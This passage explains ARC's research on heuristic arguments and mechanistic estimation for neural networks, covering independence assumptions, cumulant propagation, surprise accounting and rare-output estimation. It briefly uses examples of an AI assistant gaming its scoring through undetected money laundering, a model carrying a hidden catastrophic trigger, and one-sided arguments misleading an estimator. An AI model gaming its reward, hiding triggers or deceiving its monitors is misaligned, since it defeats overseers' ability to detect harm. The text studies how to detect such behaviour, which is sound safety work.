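Nobody seems to have published a hybrid in which the part that holds with certainty is a mechanistic explanation. The attention scores of the Max-of-K model would be a natural place to start, because their remainder is a fixed matrix and random vectors can bound its effect on every input. After a nonlinear layer, the size of the remainder depends on the input, so measuring it by sampling requires sampling inputs, and the sample may miss the rare inputs on which the remainder is large.

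## Estimates that assume independence unless shown otherwise

A sampled bound can be wrong only if the program's own random choices are unlucky, so it is reliable whatever pattern the weights contain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers proofs about large networks unworkable and is willing to give up this reliability too. It proposes calculating a best guess from the weights, assuming that the network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The guess changes when someone points out more structure. ARC calls the reasoning behind such a guess a heuristic argument or heuristic explanation.

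### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues set out the idea in 2022, building on a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. If we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, the default guess for the average of their product is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

They call this the presumption of independence. For two events, it means multiplying their probabilities.

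Their model case is the number of twin primes. The presumption gives x and x + 2 a probability of about 1/ln² x of both being prime, the square of the probability for a single number. Added up over all numbers below one million, these probabilities predict about 6,250 pairs. But the two events have known connections, and each one changes the estimate:

- If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime.
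- A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3. But a prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is divisible by 3. The chance is therefore only 1/2, which lowers the estimate by a quarter.
- For divisibility by 5, the chance is 3/4 instead of 4/5, which lowers the estimate by another sixteenth.

Together, the corrections for all primes raise the estimate by 32%, to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169. Mathematicians expect no further large corrections, but they can't prove that there are none.

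Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. For example, the uncorrected estimate for the number of twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one, but there are four, and this needn't have any deeper reason. The estimate can also be wrong because of a connection that nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues call it "defeasible" because a new argument can overturn it.

The equation a³ + b³ = c³ shows how large such a revision can be. It has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but if cubes and sums of two cubes were scattered independently, it would have infinitely many, though very few small ones. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. The original estimate gave a probability of 1 that a solution exists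 because it accounted only for chance, not for the possibility of an overlooked connection.

### Heuristic estimators

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for estimates, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and outputs a best guess, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even with no arguments.

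ARC gives a simple example in its summary of a later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for Y is 90. An argument that computes √101 gives a digit of 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. With all twenty computations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

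Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y) for the same arguments.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone who has proved that X is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
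- Repeating or rearranging arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of the properties are still informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities.

One candidate fails because it isn't linear. It estimates a quantity as the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so they add up to 1. But the midpoint rule estimates each product as 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2.

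Even valid arguments sometimes make an estimate worse, so the list doesn't require every argument to improve it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the first estimate was closer.

Running a network on random inputs would also fit the definition of a heuristic estimator, but Christiano and colleagues want something closer to a proof. If a program gives the same output on 1,000 random inputs, there is probably a reason, but the tests don't show what it is. They would work just as well on a copy of the program scrambled so that nobody could understand it. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator deductive if it works forward from the definition of a quantity instead of generalising from examples.

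ARC hopes to use deductive arguments to notice when a network does well for an unusual reason. Suppose an AI financial assistant scores well in training because it invests well, and a set of arguments explains this. If the assistant later scores well by laundering money in a way the scoring misses, the same arguments shouldn't predict the good score. The mismatch would be a reason to investigate.

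### Means, covariances and cumulants

One can apply the presumption to a neural network by describing the distribution of each layer's activity with a few statistics and calculating the next layer's statistics from them. Christiano and colleagues describe three versions of this method for calculations made up of additions and multiplications.

Mean propagation keeps only the average of each quantity. It computes the average of a sum exactly, but estimates the average of a product as the product of the averages. If z has a standard normal distribution, the method estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, although the true value is 1.

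Covariance propagation also keeps the covariance of each pair of quantities, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. This gives the right answer for z × z. In a network, it works as follows:

1. Start with the averages and covariances of the inputs.
2. At each weight matrix W, multiply the list of averages by W and replace the table of covariances Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
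3. At each layer of neurons, treat the neurons' inputs as jointly normal and calculate the averages and covariances of their outputs.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and return its averages.

The third step introduces the default assumption by treating the inputs as normally distributed. A normal distribution has no structure beyond its averages and covariances, so this means assuming that the inputs have no further connections between them.

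A network with one standard normal input, *x*, and two neurons that compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) shows what each statistic contributes. Each neuron's output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If the outputs were independent, their sum would have a variance of 0.68. But both depend on *x*, and at least one is always zero, so their product is always zero. Their covariance is therefore 0 − 0.40 × 0.40 = −0.16. The variance of the sum includes the covariance twice, so it is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

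Now suppose a third neuron subtracts 2 from this sum and applies ReLU. Covariance propagation treats the sum as normal with an average of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36, and estimates the third neuron's average output as 0.005. The true average is 0.017. The sum is the absolute value of *x*, which is never negative and has a long upper tail, so it exceeds 2 more often than a normal variable with the same average and variance would.

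Cumulant propagation corrects for such differences. Cumulants extend averages and covariances to larger groups of quantities. For quantities with an average of zero, the third cumulant is the average of XYZ, and the fourth is the average of WXYZ minus the part that covariances account for:

κ(W, X, Y, Z) = E[WXYZ] − Cov(W,X)Cov(Y,Z) − Cov(W,Y)Cov(X,Z) − Cov(W,Z)Cov(X,Y).

All cumulants from the third on are zero for a normal distribution. The default is to assume that any untracked cumulant is zero. In the example, the sum has a third cumulant of 0.22, and including it raises the estimate for the third neuron to 0.016.

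| What the estimate includes | Variance of the sum | Third neuron's average output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averages and variances | 0.68 | 0.027 |
| Covariance of the two neurons | 0.36 | 0.005 |
| Third cumulant of the sum | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| True value | 0.36 | 0.017 |

The last column also shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Accounting for the shared input corrects the variance but moves the estimate for the third neuron slightly further from its true value.

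A layer with 1,000 neurons has a million pairs and a billion triples to track. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider sparse versions, in which an argument is a list of the groups worth tracking and everything else counts as zero. Combining several arguments means merging their lists. In the small network, the argument that corrects the variance is a list containing the pair of neurons.

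Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe ARC's current version, which tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order. To get through a layer of neurons, it uses a series in powers of the covariance. If two neurons' inputs have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a covariance of *c*, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

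c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

For the two neurons in the example, *c* is −1, and the first three terms add up to −0.164, close to the true −0.159. Different neurons in a random network of large width *n* have much smaller covariances, typically around 1/√*n*. At a width of 1,000, the second term is only about 1% of the first, so cutting the series short adds little error. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately, without cutting the series short.

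The sparse version of cumulant propagation has five of the six properties but doesn't respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a variance of 1, and an argument points out that Cov(X,Y) and Cov(Y,Z) are both 0.9. The method assumes that Cov(X,Z) is zero, because nobody has mentioned it. The variance of X − 2Y + Z then comes out as

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 = −1.2,

although a variance can't be negative. Two quantities that both follow Y so closely must also be related to each other. A better default for Cov(X,Z) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a variance of 0.42.

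Tracking every pair solves the problem for covariances with a moderate increase in computation, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no solution for higher cumulants that avoids an exponential increase. Replacing negative estimates with zero would break linearity and discard the information used to compute them.

### An estimate for the Max-of-K model

ARC has tried this approach on the Max-of-K task. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) presents a program that uses a model's weights to estimate its soft accuracy, which is the average probability the model gives to the right answer. The model again has 64 tokens and a width of 32, but it reads ten different numbers instead of four.

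The program represents each distribution by ten numbers. It sorts the possible values into ten groups of equal probability and keeps the average of each group. To combine two distributions, it assumes independence, works out all 100 combinations of group averages, and sorts the results into ten new groups. It goes through the possible largest numbers one at a time. If the largest number is 40, for example, the steps are as follows:

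1. For each possible query, find the distribution of the attention score of 40 and of a random smaller number. The program multiplies out the attention-score matrix, so these distributions are exact apart from the grouping.
2. Calculate the attention weight on 40 by treating its score and the scores of the other nine tokens as independent draws.
3. Estimate each logit as the sum of the contributions from 40, from the smaller numbers, from the direct path and from position, again treating them as independent.
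4. Convert the logits into probabilities and take the average probability of the answer 40.

The soft accuracy is the average of these results over all possible largest numbers, weighted by how often each occurs. The calculation takes about three seconds.

Some of the independence assumptions are clearly false. Wu's program treats the attention each smaller number receives as unrelated to that number's effect on the logits, although both depend on which number it is. The sub-cubic proof also separates the two, but it has to combine their worst values, while Wu's program combines typical ones.

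According to the Alignment Research Center, the program roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The table compares the program's result with the bounds that Gross and colleagues proved.

| | Input | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-cubic proof | 4 numbers | accuracy | at least 0.702 |
| Cubic proof | 4 numbers | accuracy | at least 0.953 |
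| True value | 4 numbers | accuracy | 0.9992 |
| Wu's estimate | 10 different numbers | soft accuracy | 0.99992 |
| Value Wu reports for the model | 10 different numbers | soft accuracy | 0.99990 |

The estimate is much closer to the truth than either bound, but the two groups of figures aren't directly comparable because they differ in input length and measure. The value of 0.99990 presumably comes from sampling, since there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. The remaining difference of 0.00002 may therefore not mean much. Guessing 1 would also have been nearly right for a model this good.

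Wu therefore also tested the program on 100 damaged copies of the model, made by adding random noise to every weight. Its estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten groups consistently lowered them, so the coarse grouping may explain part of the excess. Wu considered the program "clearly doing something right" and noted that it has few settings to adjust and that he hadn't used the test results to improve it. But valid lower bounds can't be too high on average, as these estimates were.

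### Surprise accounting

The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound together indicate how good the underlying explanation is. Heuristic arguments need a different measure, since they don't give bounds. The Alignment Research Center proposes counting how many coincidences are left once one has the explanation, and calls this surprise accounting. An event with probability *p* counts as log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads counts as one bit. The total has two parts:

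total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of details in it that had to be right for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs go into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

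| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false, so each adds one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so once we notice that the final gate is an OR, each output adds only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. Noticing this adds one bit, because the gate could have been an AND.

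Each connection in one half of the circuit has a counterpart in the other, and the NOT gates follow a pattern across these pairs. In each of the eight pairs that come from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to describe, one for each pair. It means that the halves receive opposite inputs and so tend to disagree. If the remaining gates were random, this tendency would halve at each layer, from a correlation of −1 at the inputs to −0.125 at the final gate. The probability of "true" then rises from 0.75 to 0.78125, which saves 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 needed to describe the pattern.

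The pattern becomes more useful when combined with a second one. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate, which takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. "Not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the two halves always output opposite values. One of them is always true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true".

Surprise accounting can compare all of these explanations, even though only the last is a proof. ARC describes the surprise of the explanation as analogous to proof length, and the surprise given the explanation as analogous to the tightness of a bound. Both surprises are measured in bits, so they can be added, whereas nothing determines how much extra proof length a tighter bound is worth.

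A brute-force proof scores no better on this measure than having no explanation. For the circuit, it would score 256 + 0 bits. Christiano and colleagues argued in an early version of the idea that checking every input replaces one unexplained fact with a long list of steps that each work out for no apparent reason.

ARC knows that the circuit has no further pattern to find, because it built one half at random and derived the other half from the first. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For the Max-of-K model, Wu takes the limit on total surprise to be roughly the number of weights. He hadn't done the full accounting for his estimate, but he strongly suspected that its surprise exceeds this limit, so the estimate may be a poor explanation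 even if it is accurate.

For large networks, ARC hopes to automate the search. It would start with a general form of explanation with many adjustable parameters, and use gradient descent to reduce the total surprise while the network trains.

### Unpredictable errors

Surprise accounting scores explanations, but it doesn't determine how an estimator should combine several arguments into one number. "Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators" looks for a rule for doing so, starting from the idea that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable. If the available arguments show that an estimate is probably too low, the estimator should already have raised it.

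One way to make this precise is to have the estimator predict its own future estimates. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set contained in it. The requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square root example, the estimate is 90.5 after the argument about √101. The next digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the best guess for the next estimate is also 90.5. The next estimate was 90, but nobody could have predicted whether it would rise or fall without computing the digit.

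ARC sees two problems with this requirement. A program could meet it by recognising questions about its own estimates and copying the required answer, without being any better at estimating. The requirement also does little to determine the answers to simple questions, since it applies only to quantities that include the estimator's own code.

ARC therefore tried a version that tests the errors over many quantities Y drawn from some distribution. For a chosen predictor X, it requires

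E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X] = 0,

which means that X can't be used to correct the estimate. Suppose Y is 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are independent standard normal numbers. The estimate 3*b* is right on average, but its error is 2*a*, so anyone who knows *a* can predict the error. Adding 2*a* to the estimate fixes this.

Linear regression always finds the right corrections, but computing them can take far too long. ARC's main example is the average product of *n* normal variables, each with an average of zero. This equals a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables have 654,729,075 such pairings. One argument might give the total of some of the terms, and another the total of an overlapping set. Adding them would count the overlap twice. Regression would weight the totals correctly, but ARC proved that finding the exact weights is at least as hard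 as an NP-complete problem. In another case, regression could give negative estimates for a quantity that can't be negative.

ARC concluded that this version isn't the right formalisation and left open what the right one is. It still thinks an estimator should satisfy linearity and respect for proofs, but an estimator can satisfy both and still behave unreasonably. ARC has since focused on modelling the distribution of a network's activity layer by layer, as cumulant propagation does.

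### Proofs for the structure, defaults for the rest

Gross prefers to prove what he can about the structured parts of a network and treat the rest as random by default. Under this approach, the presumption of independence would apply only to the numbers in which nobody has found a pattern.

This approach could help with the attention scores of the Max-of-K model. The spread within each row of the remainder only has to stay below 7, the step between neighbouring tokens, but the short proof could not get its bound below 97. Gross and colleagues found an average spread of 1.31 with random matrices, which can serve as the default guess. This guess leads to the right conclusion because the true spread, 1.85, is also below 7.

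But 1.31 is too low. Judging by how much the random matrices varied, a value of 1.85 would have seemed extremely unlikely, because the calculated uncertainty doesn't allow for patterns nobody has noticed. In this model the margin is large enough that the error doesn't change the conclusion. In general, though, assuming independence gives no limit on how wrong the estimate can be, or in which direction. A theorem about the structured part doesn't solve this problem, because the conclusion still depends on the guess about the remainder.

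A proof is valid whoever wrote it, but the source of the arguments also matters for a heuristic estimator, because someone can mislead it with arguments that are all true. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. The default estimate is 0, and the true sum is probably within 200 of it. Someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 5,000.

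Hearing from both sides doesn't always solve the problem. If a third of the terms in a sum are +2 and the rest are −1, they roughly cancel. But if two opponents take turns revealing terms, one reveals a +2 and the other a −1, so the estimate rises by 1 each round and reaches 1,000 after 1,000 rounds. Christiano and colleagues conclude that anyone using arguments from an untrusted source also has to consider how that source chose them.

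## How reliable independence-based estimates are

An estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong with no sign of the error in the calculation. In ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three one-in-a-million conditions, multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. But if a single hidden trigger causes all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. An untrusted source can make the error worse by choosing which true arguments to present.

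A valid proof can't be wrong, and an estimate from a large random sample is very unlikely to be far off. ARC had no comparable standard for its estimates until 2025, when it set the goal of doing at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is ARC's name for the belief that this is always possible.

### The matching sampling principle

The principle concerns the average output of a network M with weights θ over random inputs x. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. In its first version, the principle says that for any weights there is an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights, that lets G meet three requirements:

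- G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² × Var[M(x)], where Var[M(x)] is the variance of the output over random inputs.
- It is mechanistic, which means that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

G's squared error must be no larger than the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. If a network answers correctly half the time, its variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its estimate must be within half a percentage point of the true accuracy.

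ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher, gives a rough rule that an estimator should never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose the default estimate for a program's average output is 0, and G checks 100 of the program's 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 each time. An estimate based on sampling would be close to 1. A mechanistic estimator has to output 100/2ⁿ, because only 100 outputs are known and there is no known reason for the others to be similar. It may output 1 only if the explanation supplies such a reason.

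This rule makes sense if the network might behave well only where people look. But it also means that the estimator can stay wrong in the face of evidence that would convince almost anyone. The post illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. The default guess is one half, and each number the estimator checks changes only that number's own contribution. The post admits that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". It works only if even and odd cases are equally common, which mathematicians have proved, and if different numbers are uncorrelated, which they haven't. (The default does well in this case. Up to one million, the odd cases lead by 530, and random signs would typically give a lead of up to about 1,000 one way or the other.)

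ARC argues that mechanistic estimates can keep up with sampling because any error too large to be chance must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs might output "true" 49% of the time when the default estimate is 50%. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. If it arises because several gates share an input, the explanation can include that fact. In the small circuit "(A and B) and (B and C)", treating the two halves as independent gives a probability of 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because B appears in both.

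The other possibility is that only ten of the 100 inputs matter, and the circuit outputs "true" for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% itself has no explanation, but an explanation can still identify the ten inputs, which lets G check the combinations one by one. If G has time to check only 512, it assumes 50% for the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC asks only for estimates that match sampling because understanding a network gives only a small advantage when much of its behaviour is patternless detail.

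### Contexts, and where explanations come from

The first version of the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, called the context, and asking for good estimates on average over random contexts:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

For a network that plays chess, *c* could be a starting position and *x* the random choices during the game. The explanation can hold about as many numbers as the network has weights. There are far more positions than that, so it can't list the answer for each one and has to describe how the network plays.

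G doesn't have to be accurate in every context. A context could be a complicated program that M runs, and the explanation can't describe that program's structure because the same explanation has to be used for all contexts.

Because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it, ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle adds an algorithm that builds the explanation as the network trains. This algorithm receives the same random numbers as the training algorithm and takes at most a fixed multiple of its time. The estimates must then match sampling on average over both the randomness of training and the contexts. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

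This version also partly addresses the worry about selected arguments. G doesn't check whether the explanation is true, but the developers chose the algorithm that produces it, and an algorithm that gave one-sided explanations would fail the accuracy requirement. ARC doesn't require explanations that G can check, because some true explanations would fail that test. For example, training might try many random networks and keep the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining algorithm can output this fact, but it can't identify anything in the weights that would quickly confirm it. Requiring checkable explanations would mean giving G more time, by a factor as large as the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

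### Random problems

ARC has mostly worked on problems with random parameters. These problems have no structure to explain, so the explanation can be empty. The table shows how ARC's estimates compare with sampling.

| Problem | Compared with sampling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random halfspaces | roughly as good or better | derivation |
| Random logical formulas | roughly as good or better | derivation |
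| Permanents with entries +1 and −1 | as good | simple argument |
| Permanents with entries 0 and 1 | worse | derivation |
| Very wide random networks, polynomial neurons | better | proof |
| Random ReLU networks, width 256, 2 or 4 hidden layers | better in most settings | measurement |
| The same with 8 hidden layers | worse at the most expensive setting | measurement |
| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer | unknown | partial solution |
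| All networks | at least as good | conjecture |

The halfspace problem is to find the probability that a random vector *x* has a nonnegative dot product with each of *k* other random vectors. Each condition holds half the time, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ. But when two of the *k* vectors point in similar directions, *x* tends to meet both conditions or neither. For two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is 0.1, the true probability is 0.26594, compared with an estimate of 0.25.

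ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that takes in one vector at a time. It replaces each yes-or-no condition with a polynomial, multiplies it into the running product, and then simplifies the result by keeping only the part that matters most for the final estimate. For the two vectors above, straight lines are almost enough. The best linear approximation to the condition "v·x is at least zero" is

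1/2 + (v·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying the two approximations and averaging over *x* gives 1/4 + 0.1/(2π), or 0.26592. With more computation, the method can keep higher-degree terms and account for connections among larger groups of vectors.

A similar method estimates how many assignments satisfy a random formula whose conditions each involve three variables. Each condition excludes one eighth of the assignments. With 20 variables and 50 conditions, treating the conditions as independent gives an estimate of about 1,300 satisfying assignments out of a million. The method then corrects this estimate for variables that appear in several conditions.

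The permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. There are *n*! of these products, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for *n* = 20. In 2025 ARC listed permanents of random matrices with entries +1 and −1 among the problems it had solved. In a later post, ARC called that case trivial, because the products are uncorrelated, so estimating the unchecked ones as zero does as well as sampling. With entries 0 and 1, the products are correlated because two of them can share entries, and ARC's method still does worse than sampling.

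### Wide random networks

In 2025 ARC had experiments and a sketch of a proof for random networks. Wu and colleagues published the full result in May 2026. Their networks consist only of weight matrices and layers of neurons, with independent, normally distributed weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks the correlations within groups of up to K neurons.

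Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a large width *n*, the method reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², compared with *n*²/ε² for sampling. The theorem applies only to neurons that compute polynomials and to squared errors no larger than about 1/*n*². They believe that it extends to other neurons, including ReLU, but they haven't proved this. They also conjecture that the squared error is at most of the order of (L/*n*)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers, which would mean that deeper networks have to be wider.

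ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed about a thousandth of the computation that sampling takes for the same error, and with four layers they needed between a hundredth and a tenth. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked groups of four neurons. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time the method is often slower than sampling, which the paper attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

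Simply cutting short the series that cumulant propagation uses at each layer of neurons is unsafe for variances, and for any larger group in which the same neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues found this by analysing the errors mathematically, and added two corrections. One of the experiments shows that without these corrections, the squared error stays about the same however wide the network is.

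The theorem shows that these estimates are reliable for most random networks. If the average squared error is e², at most one network in 100 can have a squared error above 100e². This guarantee depends on the weights being drawn independently at random. A trained network's weights aren't drawn that way, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to it, whereas a guarantee from sampling would.

The method is also less reliable for deep networks. *Wide random MLPs* leaves open how to match sampling when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width. AIcrowd, a competition platform, says the existing methods "break down as the depth grows". In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve ARC's estimates for random networks, and ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

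### Trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder than the base case.

Training might create connections that involve many neurons at once if they lower the loss, though such connections are very unlikely to matter in a random network. Suppose 20 quantities are each +1 or −1, and their product is always +1. Any 19 of them can still be independent. An estimator that tracks groups of up to 19 finds no connection and estimates the average of the product as 0, although the true value is 1. Anyone who ran the network a few times would see that the product is always +1.

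The first trained network that ARC seriously attempted has one very wide hidden layer with random weights, followed by a second layer of trained weights. Cumulant propagation may not work here, because the connections within small groups may not be the largest ones. ARC instead approximates the calculation before the last activation function with a polynomial and uses its coefficients as the explanation. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the coefficients fit in the explanation, and ARC thinks they can be learned during training. The average output then follows from an infinite sum over combinations of these coefficients. ARC can approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, but at the end of 2025 it had no efficient method for less extreme cases.

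In the 2026 post, an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands, that good toy examples would be a major success, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". One idea is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. In the example above, this distribution would include the rule that the 20 signs multiply to +1, and the independence assumptions would apply only to what is left.

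Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a random network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They lowered a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two networks, without running either on any input. This worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as training moved the smaller network away from its random starting weights.

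### Rare outputs

ARC wants estimates mainly for events that are too rare to turn up in a sample. Wu and colleagues tested ARC's method on such events by replacing the last layer of neurons in a four-layer random network with a test of whether each value exceeds 3. The average output is then the probability of passing the test. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times below that threshold. It was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times below the threshold.

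The evidence from trained networks is less favourable. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small language model, given random input text, would have a particular token as its top choice. The models had one to four layers, and the probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. Wu and Hilton judged the estimates by their ratio to the true probability.

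One study compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, runs the model on such inputs more often, and then corrects for this. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts for only a thousandth. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to its internal activity, and uses that distribution to estimate how often the rare output would occur.

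One version of activation extrapolation relies directly on the presumption of independence. It splits the activity in the last layer into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from each run with the second part from every run, so 65,536 runs yield more than four billion artificial combinations. If one run in 50,000 has an unusual first part and one in 50,000 has an unusual second part, the method can estimate how often both would occur together, even if they never did in the sample.

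In these trained models, both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, but searching for actual examples (importance sampling) worked better than assuming independence (activation extrapolation). *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk about this research, explains that ARC's team then moved on to theory and simpler models, such as the random networks above.

Importance sampling needs a search that can find the dangerous inputs, a weakness ARC hopes to avoid. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No search will find that input, but an analysis of the weights might still reveal that the model checks for it.

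The matching sampling principle guarantees little about rare events. An event with a small probability *p* has a variance of about *p*, so an estimator with the time for N runs is allowed a squared error of up to *p*/N. Guessing zero has a squared error of *p*², which is within this limit whenever *p* is below 1/N, so an estimator can satisfy the principle for events this rare by always guessing zero. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about a lock that opens for only one combination. Zero is an extremely accurate estimate of how often a random combination opens it, but this estimate takes no work and gives no information about the lock.

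A former ARC researcher, who left in January 2025 and had become very sceptical of the overall plan, raised the related problem that an estimate's error can hide a small probability. Suppose the estimated probability of a catastrophe is a sum of many terms with a combined error of one in a million. The estimate then can't detect a true probability of one in a billion, and a developer who trains the model to lower the estimate may be lowering the error rather than the true probability. ARC hopes that estimators that match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, but it hasn't yet shown this for any trained network.

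### Does every coincidence have a reason?

ARC's plan depends on the belief that whenever an independence-based estimate is far off, there is a reason that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described a similar principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. A belief this broad is hard to test, so ARC turned it into a precise conjecture about circuits.

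The circuits are reversible, meaning different inputs always give different outputs, and each has 3*n* bits of input and output. The property is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1/1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, we would expect about 1,024 of those inputs to give outputs ending in ten zeros. The probability that none would is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with this property must be special in some way.

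The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a fast checking program V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, such that

- for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

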